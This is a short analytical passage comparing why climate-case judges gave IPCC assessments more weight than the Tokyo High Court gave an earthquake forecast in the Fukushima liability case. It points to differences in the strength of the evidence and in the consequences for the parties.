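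The climate judges gave an official assessment more authority than the Tokyo High Court gave the earthquake forecast. The strength of the evidence explains much of the difference. The IPCC draws on thousands of studies, while the Japanese seismologists had three old earthquakes and graded their own probability estimate C. The consequences for the defendants also differed, since the High Court was deciding whether a few individuals should pay ¥13.3 trillion. States can respond to climate change gradually, so nobody had to show that the evidence justified closing every power station at once. Both climate opinions also let the measures vary with what a country can afford, so a poor country may do less than a rich one. But the IPCC publishes its reports for free, so no government can easily claim ignorance of their contents.
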